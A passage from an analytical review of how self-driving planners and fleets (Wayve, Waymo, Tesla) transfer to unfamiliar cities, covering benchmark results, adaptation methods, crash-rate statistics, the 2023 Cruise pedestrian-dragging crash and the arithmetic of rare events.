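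| Training city | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The three planners each trained on one American city did worst in Singapore, which could reflect the difference in driving side, but so did the planner trained on Singapore. It scored 41.0 there, slightly below the other three, so a low score in Singapore is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. The comparison is limited because the Singapore planner had the least training data and the Singapore test contained only 13 drives.

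### Does a better encoder solve the problem?

The abstract presents self-supervised pretraining as a remedy. Its best example is an I-JEPA encoder trained on nuScenes driving images instead of general photographs. With this encoder, the Boston-trained planner had a path error of 0.95 m in Singapore instead of 5.86 m. The error ratio fell to 1.20 and the collision ratio to 0.75.

The ratio is better partly because the home error was higher with this encoder, at 0.79 m compared with 0.60 m for the standard one. Dividing the 0.95 m by the standard encoder's home error gives about 1.6, which is still a large improvement. The supplementary tables list a home error of 1.38 m for what appears to be the same planner, which would mean that it planned better in Singapore than in the city where it trained. Those tables also list several planners with errors that are identical in both cities to the last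 digit, which looks like a copying mistake.

The remedy did not work in both directions either. When the planner trained on Singapore with this encoder, its path error was 2.50 m in Singapore, according to the main table, and 3.50 m in Boston. A version of the encoder for square images instead of rectangular ones reversed the pattern, doing well in Boston after training on Singapore (0.64 m) but badly in Singapore after training on Boston (4.05 m). It is hard to see why image shape would cause this reversal. Chance may be a better explanation, since Codevilla and colleagues found large differences between training runs of the same driving network.

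Singapore may not have been entirely new to the encoder. Naeinian and colleagues don't say that they removed it from the pretraining images. If they left it in, the encoder had already been trained on images of the test city's streets, though not on how anyone drove there. A company could do the same by recording unlabelled video in a new city, but that would no longer be zero-shot transfer for the whole system.

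Self-supervision alone is not enough either. An I-JEPA encoder that had learned from general photographs, and whose weights stayed fixed while the planner trained, had errors of 0.60 m in Boston and 5.87 m in Singapore, almost the same as the standard encoder. Its collision rate in Singapore was lower, at 1.76%. Three encoders that started from random weights had errors of 3.64 to 3.78 m in Singapore. The standard encoder did worse than all three, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

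On NAVSIM, the benefit was up to 4%, according to the abstract. The gains were clearest in a version of TransFuser without lidar. With lidar, the remedy could make results worse. Twelve planners trained on Singapore used encoders that had learned from nuScenes images, and their average scores in the American cities ranged from 25.7 to 43.7, compared with 48.9 for the ordinary encoder. The choice of encoder can change the outcome a great deal, but these experiments don't identify one that transfers reliably.

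### Adjusting the planner during the drive

A planner could also adapt once it is driving in a new city. Fang and colleagues developed a method that changes a few of the planner's weights as it processes new images. The method needs no labels from the new city because it uses two signals that are available on the road.

One quantity the method minimises is the planner's uncertainty about what the cameras show. If *q* is the planner's confidence that it has detected a certain kind of object, its uncertainty is −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*), which is largest at *q* = 0.5 and falls to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. Reducing this uncertainty makes the planner more decisive, but it can still be wrong, so the method also compares an earlier plan with the car's present position and adds the squared distance between them to the total it minimises. It keeps a change to the weights only if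 this distance becomes smaller, and it restores the original weights at the end of each short drive. In SparseDrive it adjusts 7,680 of about 86 million weights, which takes about 18 milliseconds per frame.

In Singapore, adaptation reduced the path error of the Boston-trained SparseDrive from 1.32 to 1.25 m in Holland Village, from 1.06 to 0.90 m in One-North, and from 1.08 to 0.98 m in Queenstown. This recovered 10%, 36% and 21% of the extra error compared with Boston. The collision rate also fell in all three districts, most clearly in One-North, from 0.45% to 0.25%. Before adaptation, the collision rates in Singapore were about 10 to 51 times the Boston rate of 0.01%, while the path errors were only roughly double. The collision ratios are very unstable because the Boston rate is so close to zero.

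The test conditions probably helped the method. A human drove the car in the recordings, so its position at each moment gave the planner information about how someone had just driven in Singapore. If the planner had been driving, the car would mostly have gone where the planner sent it, and comparing the plan with the outcome would have revealed less.

Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop simulations on ten routes, using images with heavy noise instead of a new city. Adaptation raised the driving scores of all five planners, but one whose score had dropped from 83 to 41 because of the noise recovered only to 45. Where they had tried several settings for a planner, they reported the one with the best score after adaptation, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

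This kind of adaptation would also make a fleet harder to manage. Cars that adjust their weights on different streets are no longer exact copies of one another, so a test of the original weights would not fully cover what each car runs. Restoring those weights after every drive limits the problem.

### Learning a new city from its map

Companies that enter a new city usually send out human drivers to record it first. Wang and colleagues tried to do without those recordings. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy cloned from 3,200 nine-second drives in Boston. It also needs a map of Singapore's lanes, the speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. A program places cars on the map and gives each a destination, and copies of the policy learn by self-play on 25,600 such scenes.

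The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty keeps the new policy π close to the Boston policy π₀:

training objective = reward term − 0.08 × *D*(π₀ ‖ π).

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when π gives a low probability to actions that are likely under π₀. The policy therefore tends to keep the human habits it learned in Boston unless changing them would increase the reward substantially. Training took a billion simulated steps, or 72 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

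In closed-loop tests on Singapore roads, a drive counted as a success if the car came within two metres of its destination in nine seconds. The unchanged Boston policy succeeded in 42% of drives. A policy cloned from 3,200 Singapore drives reached 55%, and the NOMAD policies reached 87–94%, depending on the saved version. When Wang and colleagues converted the human drives into the policy's fixed set of movements and replayed them, only 88% succeeded, so a score above 88% does not mean that the policy drives better than people.

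Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The Boston policy failed by leaving the road in 36% of drives, and NOMAD cut this to 0.9%. Failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. However, the same policy controlled every moving car in these tests, so the collision rate could be higher in traffic with local drivers.

In the opposite direction, a policy trained on Singapore succeeded in 37% of the Boston drives without adaptation, slightly less than the Boston policy managed in Singapore. NOMAD raised the success rate in Boston to 86%. Success rate is a different measure from path error, but the comparison without adaptation does not support the idea that Boston to Singapore is always the harder move.

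Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. Self-play on Boston's map instead of Singapore's improved the policy's driving in Singapore much less, so extra practice without the new roads was not enough. Adding human drives from Singapore improved the results only modestly. Cars trained by self-play from scratch reached almost all their destinations but drove less like humans.

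This is good evidence that a map can replace many local recordings when the problem is road layout or driving side. It is little evidence about unfamiliar scenery, because the policy received lanes and vehicles as data and never had to interpret an image. The training maps and test drives also covered the same district, One-North, so the policy had practised on the roads where it was tested. Wang and colleagues still used recordings for some of the background information. They estimated traffic density from recorded traffic and used the highest starting speed in each recorded scene as a stand-in for the speed limit. They expect traffic sensors and posted limits could supply the same information. Local customs would be harder to add, and gaps in the maps left the policy with little practice around cars parked at the kerb.

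### More cities or more hours?

A company with a fixed recording budget could collect more hours in one city or spread them over several. The NAVSIM results suggest that extra hours in one city have limited value elsewhere. Las Vegas supplied six times as much training data as Boston, but the planner trained in Las Vegas scored only 1.5 points higher in Pittsburgh and 3.8 points higher in Singapore than the one trained in Boston. Adding 28 hours from the other three cities, including Pittsburgh, to the Las Vegas data raised the Pittsburgh score from 55.1 to 75.7. Because the added data included Pittsburgh, this comparison doesn't show whether variety helps in a city missing from the training data.

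An experiment with a different kind of model addresses that question more directly. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) describes a network that uses the positions and movements of road users to predict a compressed summary of the next 2.5 seconds of traffic. If the prediction is poor, the scene gets a high surprise score. In a related experiment, researchers trained such networks on different mixtures of recordings and tested them on scenes from Miami and Austin in the public data set Argoverse 2.

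Training on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan, another public data set, gave a mean surprise score of 0.273. Drawing the same number of scenes from both nuPlan and Argoverse 2 lowered the score by 16.5%, to 0.228. Training on 200,000 scenes from Argoverse 2 alone gave 0.264, so the mixture did better than a single source with three times as many scenes.

The nuPlan scenes came from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, so the researchers' "single geography" already covered three cities on two continents. The experiment therefore compared one data set with two. The mixture had an advantage over nuPlan alone because it included scenes from Argoverse 2, the data set used for testing, but this cannot explain why it also did better than Argoverse 2 alone. Each 63,000-scene condition had only three training runs. Each network's surprise scores depend on its own learned summary of traffic, so scores from different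 networks may not be strictly comparable.

More importantly, these networks predict traffic and do not drive. A lower surprise score may help a planner, but the experiment did not test one. A more direct test would train the same planner on equal hours from one, three and ten cities, then run it in closed loop in a city absent from all three training sets.

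## Entering new cities and countries: Wayve, Waymo and Tesla

Wayve, Waymo and Tesla have all taken driving systems far from where they were trained. Their cars drove in real traffic, so these were closed-loop tests, unlike most of the experiments with Boston and Singapore. But the companies chose the routes, the amount of local preparation and the results they published. Wayve's and Tesla's cars also had a person at the wheel who could correct mistakes before they did harm. Waymo removes that person once it considers a city ready.

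### Wayve: five English cities, then three continents

Wayve grew out of Alex Kendall's doctoral research at Cambridge in 2017 and licenses an end-to-end driving model to carmakers. Kendall thought hand-written rules and detailed maps made self-driving systems expensive and inflexible, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. If he was right, a model that has learned to drive in one city should need little help in another.

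In September 2021, Wayve took a model trained in London to Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester. *Wayve tests autonomous cars in new cities* (Clarkson, 2021) reports that the model drove more than 610 km over three weeks without any training data from those cities. The routes varied in layout and traffic, and those in Manchester, for example, had more pedestrians, bus lanes and traffic lights. But all five cities share London's traffic law, signs and driving side, so the trial mainly tested the model on unfamiliar streets and traffic.

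Clarkson, writing for Virgin, an investor in Wayve, gives the distance but not how many times a safety driver took over. The result is hard to interpret without that number, since one takeover every 2 km would mean about 300 over the whole test, while one every 200 km would mean three.

The United States was a bigger change, because traffic keeps to the right and drivers may often turn right on a red light. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve's British model did worse there than at home when first tested without any American training. Performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving and 40-fold after another 400 hours. Wayve's press release, carried in Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, describes the final result as approaching the British level. If Wayve used everything it recorded, it collected about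 60 hours a week to reach 500 hours in eight weeks, which a couple of cars could supply.

Neither account defines "performance" or gives an absolute rate. If it means the distance between takeovers, a 40-fold gain could take a car from 100 metres to 4 km, or from 10 km to 400 km. But if 40 times the model's initial American performance was close to the British level, the unadapted model performed only about a fortieth as well in the United States as in Britain. Zero-shot transfer had largely failed, and a modest amount of local data recovered most of the lost performance.

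Wayve then trained a model on British and American data and tested it in Germany before training it on any German data. It performed three times as well as the British model had in its first American test. Wayve attributes this to more diverse training data. However, Germans also drive on the right, so the American data had already covered what was probably the largest difference from Britain. If all these multiples use the same scale, the German result was worse than what the model achieved in the United States after 100 hours of local data, and less than a tenth of what it achieved after 500 hours. Wayve went on to train the model with German data.

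The company also found that training on data from Britain, the United States and Germany together improved driving in each country more than training on local data alone. This is consistent with the idea that variety helps, but adding two countries also adds hours of data, and the release doesn't separate the two effects.

EVMagz reports that Wayve doubled its system's performance in Japan within a month by training on a data mixture that was 1% Japanese. According to Ingenia, Wayve trains on tens of petabytes of data, so 1% could still be a lot of video.

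### Ninety cities in ninety days

In 2025, Wayve used a single model to drive in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days without retraining it along the way. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. The routes included hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps, stormy highways in Montana and narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

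Wayve's test cars had never driven autonomously in 62% of the cities. For 47% of the cities, the training data included sparse recordings from carmakers or other fleets. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, were missing from the training data altogether.

Wayve later raised the total to more than 500 cities. In its release, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve calls all of this driving "zero-shot", meaning without city-specific fine-tuning before deployment. That is looser than the definition used here, because a city can qualify even if recordings from its streets were in the original training set. City AM's *Wayve* describes the 500-city tour as driving without first collecting local data. Wayve did not collect local data to prepare for the first 90 cities, but the model's training data already included some.

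Wayve's account of the 90 cities gives no takeover rate, although 10,000 hours of supervised driving should have produced one. A breakdown by type of city would have been especially useful. If takeovers were about as frequent in the 13 entirely new cities as in cities with plenty of training data, that would be strong evidence of zero-shot transfer.

Even a published takeover rate would depend on the supervisor and the route as well as on how well the car drives. A nervous supervisor takes over in situations the car would have handled, while a relaxed one may let it make small errors. Easy routes also lower the rate. A company can partly correct for these effects by replaying each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done next, but the estimate depends on how well the simulator imitates other road users.

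A supervised drive can show that a model handles ordinary traffic in a new place for long stretches, but not how often the car would crash alone, because the supervisor is there to prevent crashes. Even an unsupervised tour with no crashes would be weak evidence of safety, because the distances are too short. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is 200,000 miles. Over that distance, an average human driver in the American cities where Waymo operates would be expected to have between 0.4 and 1.3 injury crashes.

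Wayve has tested its cars in London since 2020 and still supervises them there. On 3 September 2026, it began carrying paying Uber passengers in the city with an operator behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that the companies had safety authorisation for 15 supervised vehicles and could give no date for driverless rides. During a demonstration two days before the launch, an operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben. One takeover is too little evidence to estimate how often operators intervene, but it shows why supervised driving in 500 cities is not comparable to driverless service in the same number.

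### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo prepares for each city separately by building a detailed map of the area and having people drive its cars there before the software does. In London, Waymo first tested the cars on a closed course, and trained local drivers then covered tens of thousands of miles on public roads. Waymo used this driving as the basis for training its software in a simulated London, and then began autonomous driving with specialists behind the wheel. This is transfer with local preparation, so we can't infer from the results how the software would have driven in London without that preparation.

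Waymo then removes the specialist. In July 2026, it announced that its cars would soon drive without one in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first carrying only employees. By September it was admitting the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its driverless service to 14 cities. Waymo usually limits the number of riders for a while with a waiting list. In Houston and Dallas, the first public rides were in February, and the service opened to everyone in August.

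Waymo also starts in each city with a limited area and limited types of road. According to Waymo, its service area in Las Vegas was 24 square miles in October 2026, when it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five other cities. It adds freeways separately. In Dallas, it planned to test driverless cars on freeways before taking riders there, months after it had started public rides on other streets. The company can therefore leave out the parts of a city where it is least confident, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its good record depends on that choice.

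Waymo plans to expand to London and Singapore, which drive on the left, but its published driverless record comes entirely from right-hand traffic. The company told AFP that it intended to carry passengers in driverless cars in London by the end of 2026, subject to government approval. In early September, Transport for London reported that no operator had yet begun the approval process for fully autonomous vehicles. Waymo has also announced plans for Munich, Madrid and Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028.

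Snow is another large change because it hides lane markings and kerbs and lengthens stopping distances. Waymo notes that its crash statistics include no appreciable snowfall, either for its own cars or for the human drivers it compares them with. The system will encounter regular snow in Denver. Preparation on snowy roads can reduce the risk, but 271 million miles in mostly mild weather cannot establish how safely the system will drive through a winter there.

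### What the crash rates show

Waymo publishes more about its results than Wayve does, and its results come from cars with no human driver. The table shows the rates of crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault, up to June 2026.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
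| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human rates come from police records for the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts them in two ways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes, and it allows for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The second adjustment raises the human rate by a factor of about 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without it, Waymo's advantage in Los Angeles, the smallest in the table, would still be about 49%, down from 65%.

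Waymo's rate is more useful for judging transfer than its percentage improvement on human drivers. The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix, so a similar Waymo rate looks much better in San Francisco as a percentage. Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86, and Atlanta, one of its newer cities, falls within that range. If the system depended heavily on long experience of particular streets, we would expect Atlanta's rate to be unusually high.

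Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher whom Waymo quotes with its June 2026 update, also considers the consistency between cities a strength of the evidence. I would put less weight on the exact ranking of the cities. Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes, and the usual 95% range for a count of seven is roughly 3 to 14, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. Atlanta could be twice as dangerous as San Francisco for a Waymo car, but even 1.7 is far below the human rate of 6.44.

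These figures also exclude new cities until they have enough miles. An earlier edition of Waymo's statistics left out Atlanta because its mileage was too low for a significant result, and the current edition covers only five areas. Public rides in a new city therefore begin well before this evidence is available.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute is a research body funded by American insurers. After the researchers removed incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, 64 Waymo crashes remained. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited operation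 in 2024, it was 4% higher, but the sample was too small to show whether the cars had a real problem in a new city.

The IIHS and Waymo figures differ most for Austin, where Waymo reports an 84% reduction, and next most for San Francisco, where it reports 90%. IIHS counted crashes with property damage as well as injuries, and the two sets of figures cover different years. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. This independent result supports the general claim, but the city figures depend much more on which crashes the researchers count.

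### Why a good average can hide a rare failure

A crash rate adds up many kinds of situation. If a car meets situation *s* on average *f*ₛ times per million miles, and each encounter has a probability *h*ₛ of leading to an injury crash, then

injury crashes per million miles = Σ *f*ₛ*h*ₛ.

Junctions, lane changes and queues have very large values of *f*, so a car that handled them badly would soon have a poor average. Waymo's low rates in five areas are good evidence that its handling of such situations carried over. At junctions, for example, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected from human drivers.

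Suppose a car meets some unusual situation once per million miles, always does the wrong thing, and injures someone one time in ten. That adds only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. In Atlanta, it would have caused about one extra crash in 8.6 million miles, too few to distinguish from chance. A mistake that is illegal but rarely causes a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus, may not affect the crash rate at all.

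Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone are also too rare to judge Waymo's safety in a single new city. Waymo had none in Atlanta. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, an average driver would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance, but would still have a chance of *e*^−1.9, or about 15%, of having none. The evidence from all five areas combined is much stronger, because Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark.

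### Tesla in China and Europe

Tesla's system, sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla released a version in China in February 2025. Unlike Waymo, Tesla put the system in cars that customers already owned, and those customers supervised it.

On Tesla's earnings call in January 2025, Elon Musk said that China did not allow the company to send training video out of the country, and that the American government did not allow it to train the system in China. Tesla had therefore used publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets and simulation. The system did learn from Chinese material, so this was not zero-shot transfer, but Tesla lacked the recordings from its own cars that it relies on elsewhere. This is the company's own account, and Musk gave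 no figures for how much video it used or how much the video helped.

Musk named bus lanes as one of the main difficulties, because many are closed to cars only at certain hours and drivers caught on camera are fined automatically. After the release, Chinese drivers posted recordings in which the system used bus lanes or bicycle lanes and turned from the wrong lane. These recordings show that the errors occurred, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people are more likely to post a bad drive than an uneventful one.

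Bus lanes are an example of concept shift. The same lane may be open to cars at 11 am and closed to them at 5 pm, so a car must know the time and get the lane's hours from the sign or a map. Videos of Chinese streets can teach a network what the lane looks like, but they are less useful for teaching the rule, particularly if they don't record the time or whether the driver was breaking the law.

In Europe, Tesla needed legal approval before it could find out how well its driver-assistance system transferred. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, but European authorities must approve such a system before customers can use it. Tesla applied through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, whose approval other European Union countries can choose to recognise. At the end of 2025 the system was still waiting for its first European approval, and RDW expected Tesla to demonstrate in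 February 2026 that the system met the requirements. Approval would cover use with an attentive driver, so it would not be evidence that the car could drive alone.

### Driving with and without detailed maps

A detailed map for self-driving records the position of lanes, kerbs, signs, crossings and traffic lights to within centimetres. The car compares the map with its sensor readings to work out exactly where it is and what lies ahead. Waymo uses such maps, while Wayve and Tesla try to work out the road layout as they drive. Cars described as "mapless" may still use an ordinary navigation map. Wayve's car had cameras and a two-dimensional map when the company first demonstrated driving on unfamiliar roads in 2019, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*.

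The best argument for detailed maps is that sensors sometimes miss things. A lorry may hide a stop sign, or worn paint may make a lane hard to see, but a map still shows both. It can also include rules that are difficult to infer from a camera image, such as the hours of a bus lane or New York's ban on turning right at a red light. People can check these entries before any car uses them.

Waymo's safety record shows that a system with maps can work without a driver on a large scale. It doesn't show how much the maps contribute, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, remote assistance and a restricted operating domain. Wang and colleagues provide some separate evidence that maps help a policy learn. Their Boston policy drove far better in a simulated Singapore after practising on Singapore's map, though it also received the lanes as data while it drove.

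One argument against detailed maps is that streets change. A Wayve executive told City AM that London has 20 times as much "dynamic construction" as San Francisco. If a crew moves a lane overnight, a car that relies on yesterday's map may drive into the roadworks. A safe car must therefore detect that the map is wrong and drive without it, and a car that can do this reliably needs the map less.

The companies' different businesses explain a good part of the disagreement. Waymo runs its own fleet of robotaxis, so it needs maps only for the areas it serves and can spread the expense over many rides. Wayve licenses software to carmakers and Tesla sells cars to the public. Drivers of those cars may go anywhere, so a system that works only in mapped cities is much less useful to them.

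A learned policy can use a map as an input, as Waymo's does, so the fact that hand-written rules can be brittle is not an argument against maps. Critics of maps often group them with such rules, as Kendall does in describing the traditional approach.

The open question is how often a car without a map misses something the map would have shown, and how often a car with a map acts on an outdated entry. A company could measure both by driving the same cars on the same streets with the map on and off, and counting takeovers. Wayve and Waymo cars may soon share London's roads, but simply comparing their records would not answer the question, because the two systems also differ in sensors, training and supervision.

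## Rare situations: the Cruise crash and training on events the fleet has hardly met

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is appropriate after many collisions, but the software chose it here because it misread where she was.

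### From the first impact to the second stop

The most detailed account is a root cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed in redacted form with the California Public Utilities Commission. The Cruise car and a Nissan had waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped onto the far crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds and paused in the Nissan's lane.

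The Cruise car accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to keep a pedestrian in a crosswalk safe.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Until then the Cruise software had tracked both accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the software began to lose track of her. A quarter of a second before impact, it detected something in the road ahead and ordered braking, but the car had slowed only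 from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

A separate part of the software then selected the car's response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others stay where it was.

The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the spot and moved on after less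 than a tenth of a second. The car reached 7.7 mph before it stopped for good, because the software treated a mismatch between its wheel speeds as a fault in the car.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. The public version of its analysis describes the collision response as a set of thresholds, severity levels and assigned manoeuvres, which sounds more like engineers' rules than a learned policy. The crash is therefore weak evidence about how learned policies generalise. It does show that rare events are a problem for rules too, since engineers must imagine a situation before they can write a rule for it. Koopman notes that Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact.

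Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the car had to order braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. People need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concludes that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman judges the car by what its sensors and computer made possible, and finds that it had enough time.

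I find Koopman's case stronger for the seconds before the pedestrian landed than for the moment she landed, when the car would have had to react instantly. A car that braked when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent says even braking then might not have prevented the second collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking calculation.

Cruise changed the software so that, by its account, the car would have stayed still on 2 October, but other unusual collisions might still have misled it. As a more general safeguard, Koopman proposes that a car that has probably hit someone should not move until remote staff approve. On 2 October, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. The revised software never had a long trial on public roads, because Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)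 closed the investigation.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, a company that tests for a million miles would see 0.1 such collisions on average, and its chance of seeing at least one is 1 − *e*^−0.1, or about 10%.

A large fleet will encounter such an event regularly. If 4,488 vehicles each drive an assumed 150 miles a day, they cover 673,200 miles a day and encounter the event about every 15 days at the higher rate, or about every five months at the lower rate. Even at the higher rate, the fleet would need about four years to record 100 examples. An event can therefore injure people repeatedly before the fleet has recorded enough examples for a policy to learn from.

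Recordings of what happens after a collision are especially scarce. NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports in which Cruise had identified a conflict with a pedestrian, and only five involved a collision between the car and the pedestrian.

There are also many kinds of rare event, which researchers call the long tail of driving. If 1,000 kinds each occur once in 10 million miles, a car encounters one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and the fleet encounters about 67 a day. A company can fix how its cars handle the kinds it has already seen, but it also needs to know how much of the tail is missing from its records.

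The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough answer. Suppose a company has sorted *N* observations into kinds, and *N*₁ of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next observation belongs to a kind it has never seen is then

*P*(new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*.

The reason is that *N*₁ of the *N* observations in the log belong to kinds that appear only once. If we remove one observation at random, the chance that its kind appears nowhere in the rest is therefore *N*₁/*N*. The next observation has about the same chance of being a new kind, provided it comes from the same source as the log.

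Say a fleet has logged 50,000 unusual encounters, and 600 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is 600/50,000, or 1.2%. If the fleet logs 500 unusual encounters a day, about six of tomorrow's should be of a new kind. The result depends on how finely the company sorts its encounters. A company with thousands of examples of "pedestrian in the road" may have none of "pedestrian on the ground after another car hit her". The estimate also doesn't measure danger, since most new kinds may be harmless.

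The estimate is unreliable in a new city because it assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The 600 single sightings reflect how often odd things happen on the streets where the fleet has driven. If the company moves from Phoenix to a city with trams, snow and left-hand traffic, the share of new kinds could jump to 10% or more on the first day, and the company couldn't have predicted that from the Phoenix log. It can start a separate count for the new city, but the estimate will be unreliable until that count is large. Repeated observations also distort the estimate in a familiar city. If fifty cars pass the same overturned lorry, they record one event fifty times, which makes the log look more complete than it is.

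### More recordings

The obvious remedy is to train on more driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by the company's safety drivers and trained 84 networks with 900,000 to 118 million weights. Each network received the recent positions of road users, the lanes and the traffic lights, and learned to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

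The prediction error fell smoothly as the researchers spent more computation *C* on training. The best fit was

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞,

where *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero and *L*∞ remains. The best use of a larger budget was to increase the number of weights in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the number of training examples in proportion to *C*^0.44. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about 4.3 times as many weights and 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving needs relatively more data because a network must see many examples to capture the less common kinds of behaviour.

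They then briefly trained the networks to follow a route and let them drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time, among replayed and simulated road users. The number of failed drives also fell towards a constant as computation increased. In the earlier comparisons, open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked planners in opposite orders, but Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared planners of different designs, while theirs changed only the scale of one design. Open-loop error may therefore be a good guide to whether a larger version of the same planner drives better, but a poor one for comparing different planners.

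The closed-loop result is limited evidence about safety because the published total combines three kinds of failure: colliding, making much more progress than the human driver had, and making much less. Collisions alone may have fallen faster or slower than the curve. The researchers chose test scenes for interest and diversity, but did not report separate results for the rarest ones.

Even this much data contains few examples of any one rare event. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would appear 0.56 times on average in 5.6 million miles, so there is about a 57% chance that the set contains none. The team chose segments partly because they were interesting, which may raise the chance of including such an event. More data from ordinary driving can still help if a policy learns something from common situations that also applies to rare ones, such as how people move when they lose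 their balance.

Smaller experiments show diminishing returns as well. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes closed-loop tests in the simulator GPUDrive on scenes that the policies had not trained on. Policies trained by behaviour cloning improved with more data but approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Policies trained by reinforcement learning had nearly stopped improving by 10,000. Each result rests on three training runs, which makes it more reliable than many in this field. But the test scenes may contain nothing unusual, so the plateau does not show how these policies would handle a rare event.

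### Generated scenes

If the fleet has never recorded an event, a company can try to simulate the sensor data for it. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates the sensor data a car would receive in a scene that may never have happened. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further on driving to also produce lidar data that matches the camera images.

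Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change what the Waymo car does to see, for example, whether it could have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the lanes, traffic lights and other road users. And they can use words to ask for a change, such as snow or nightfall, or for a whole new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded street. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

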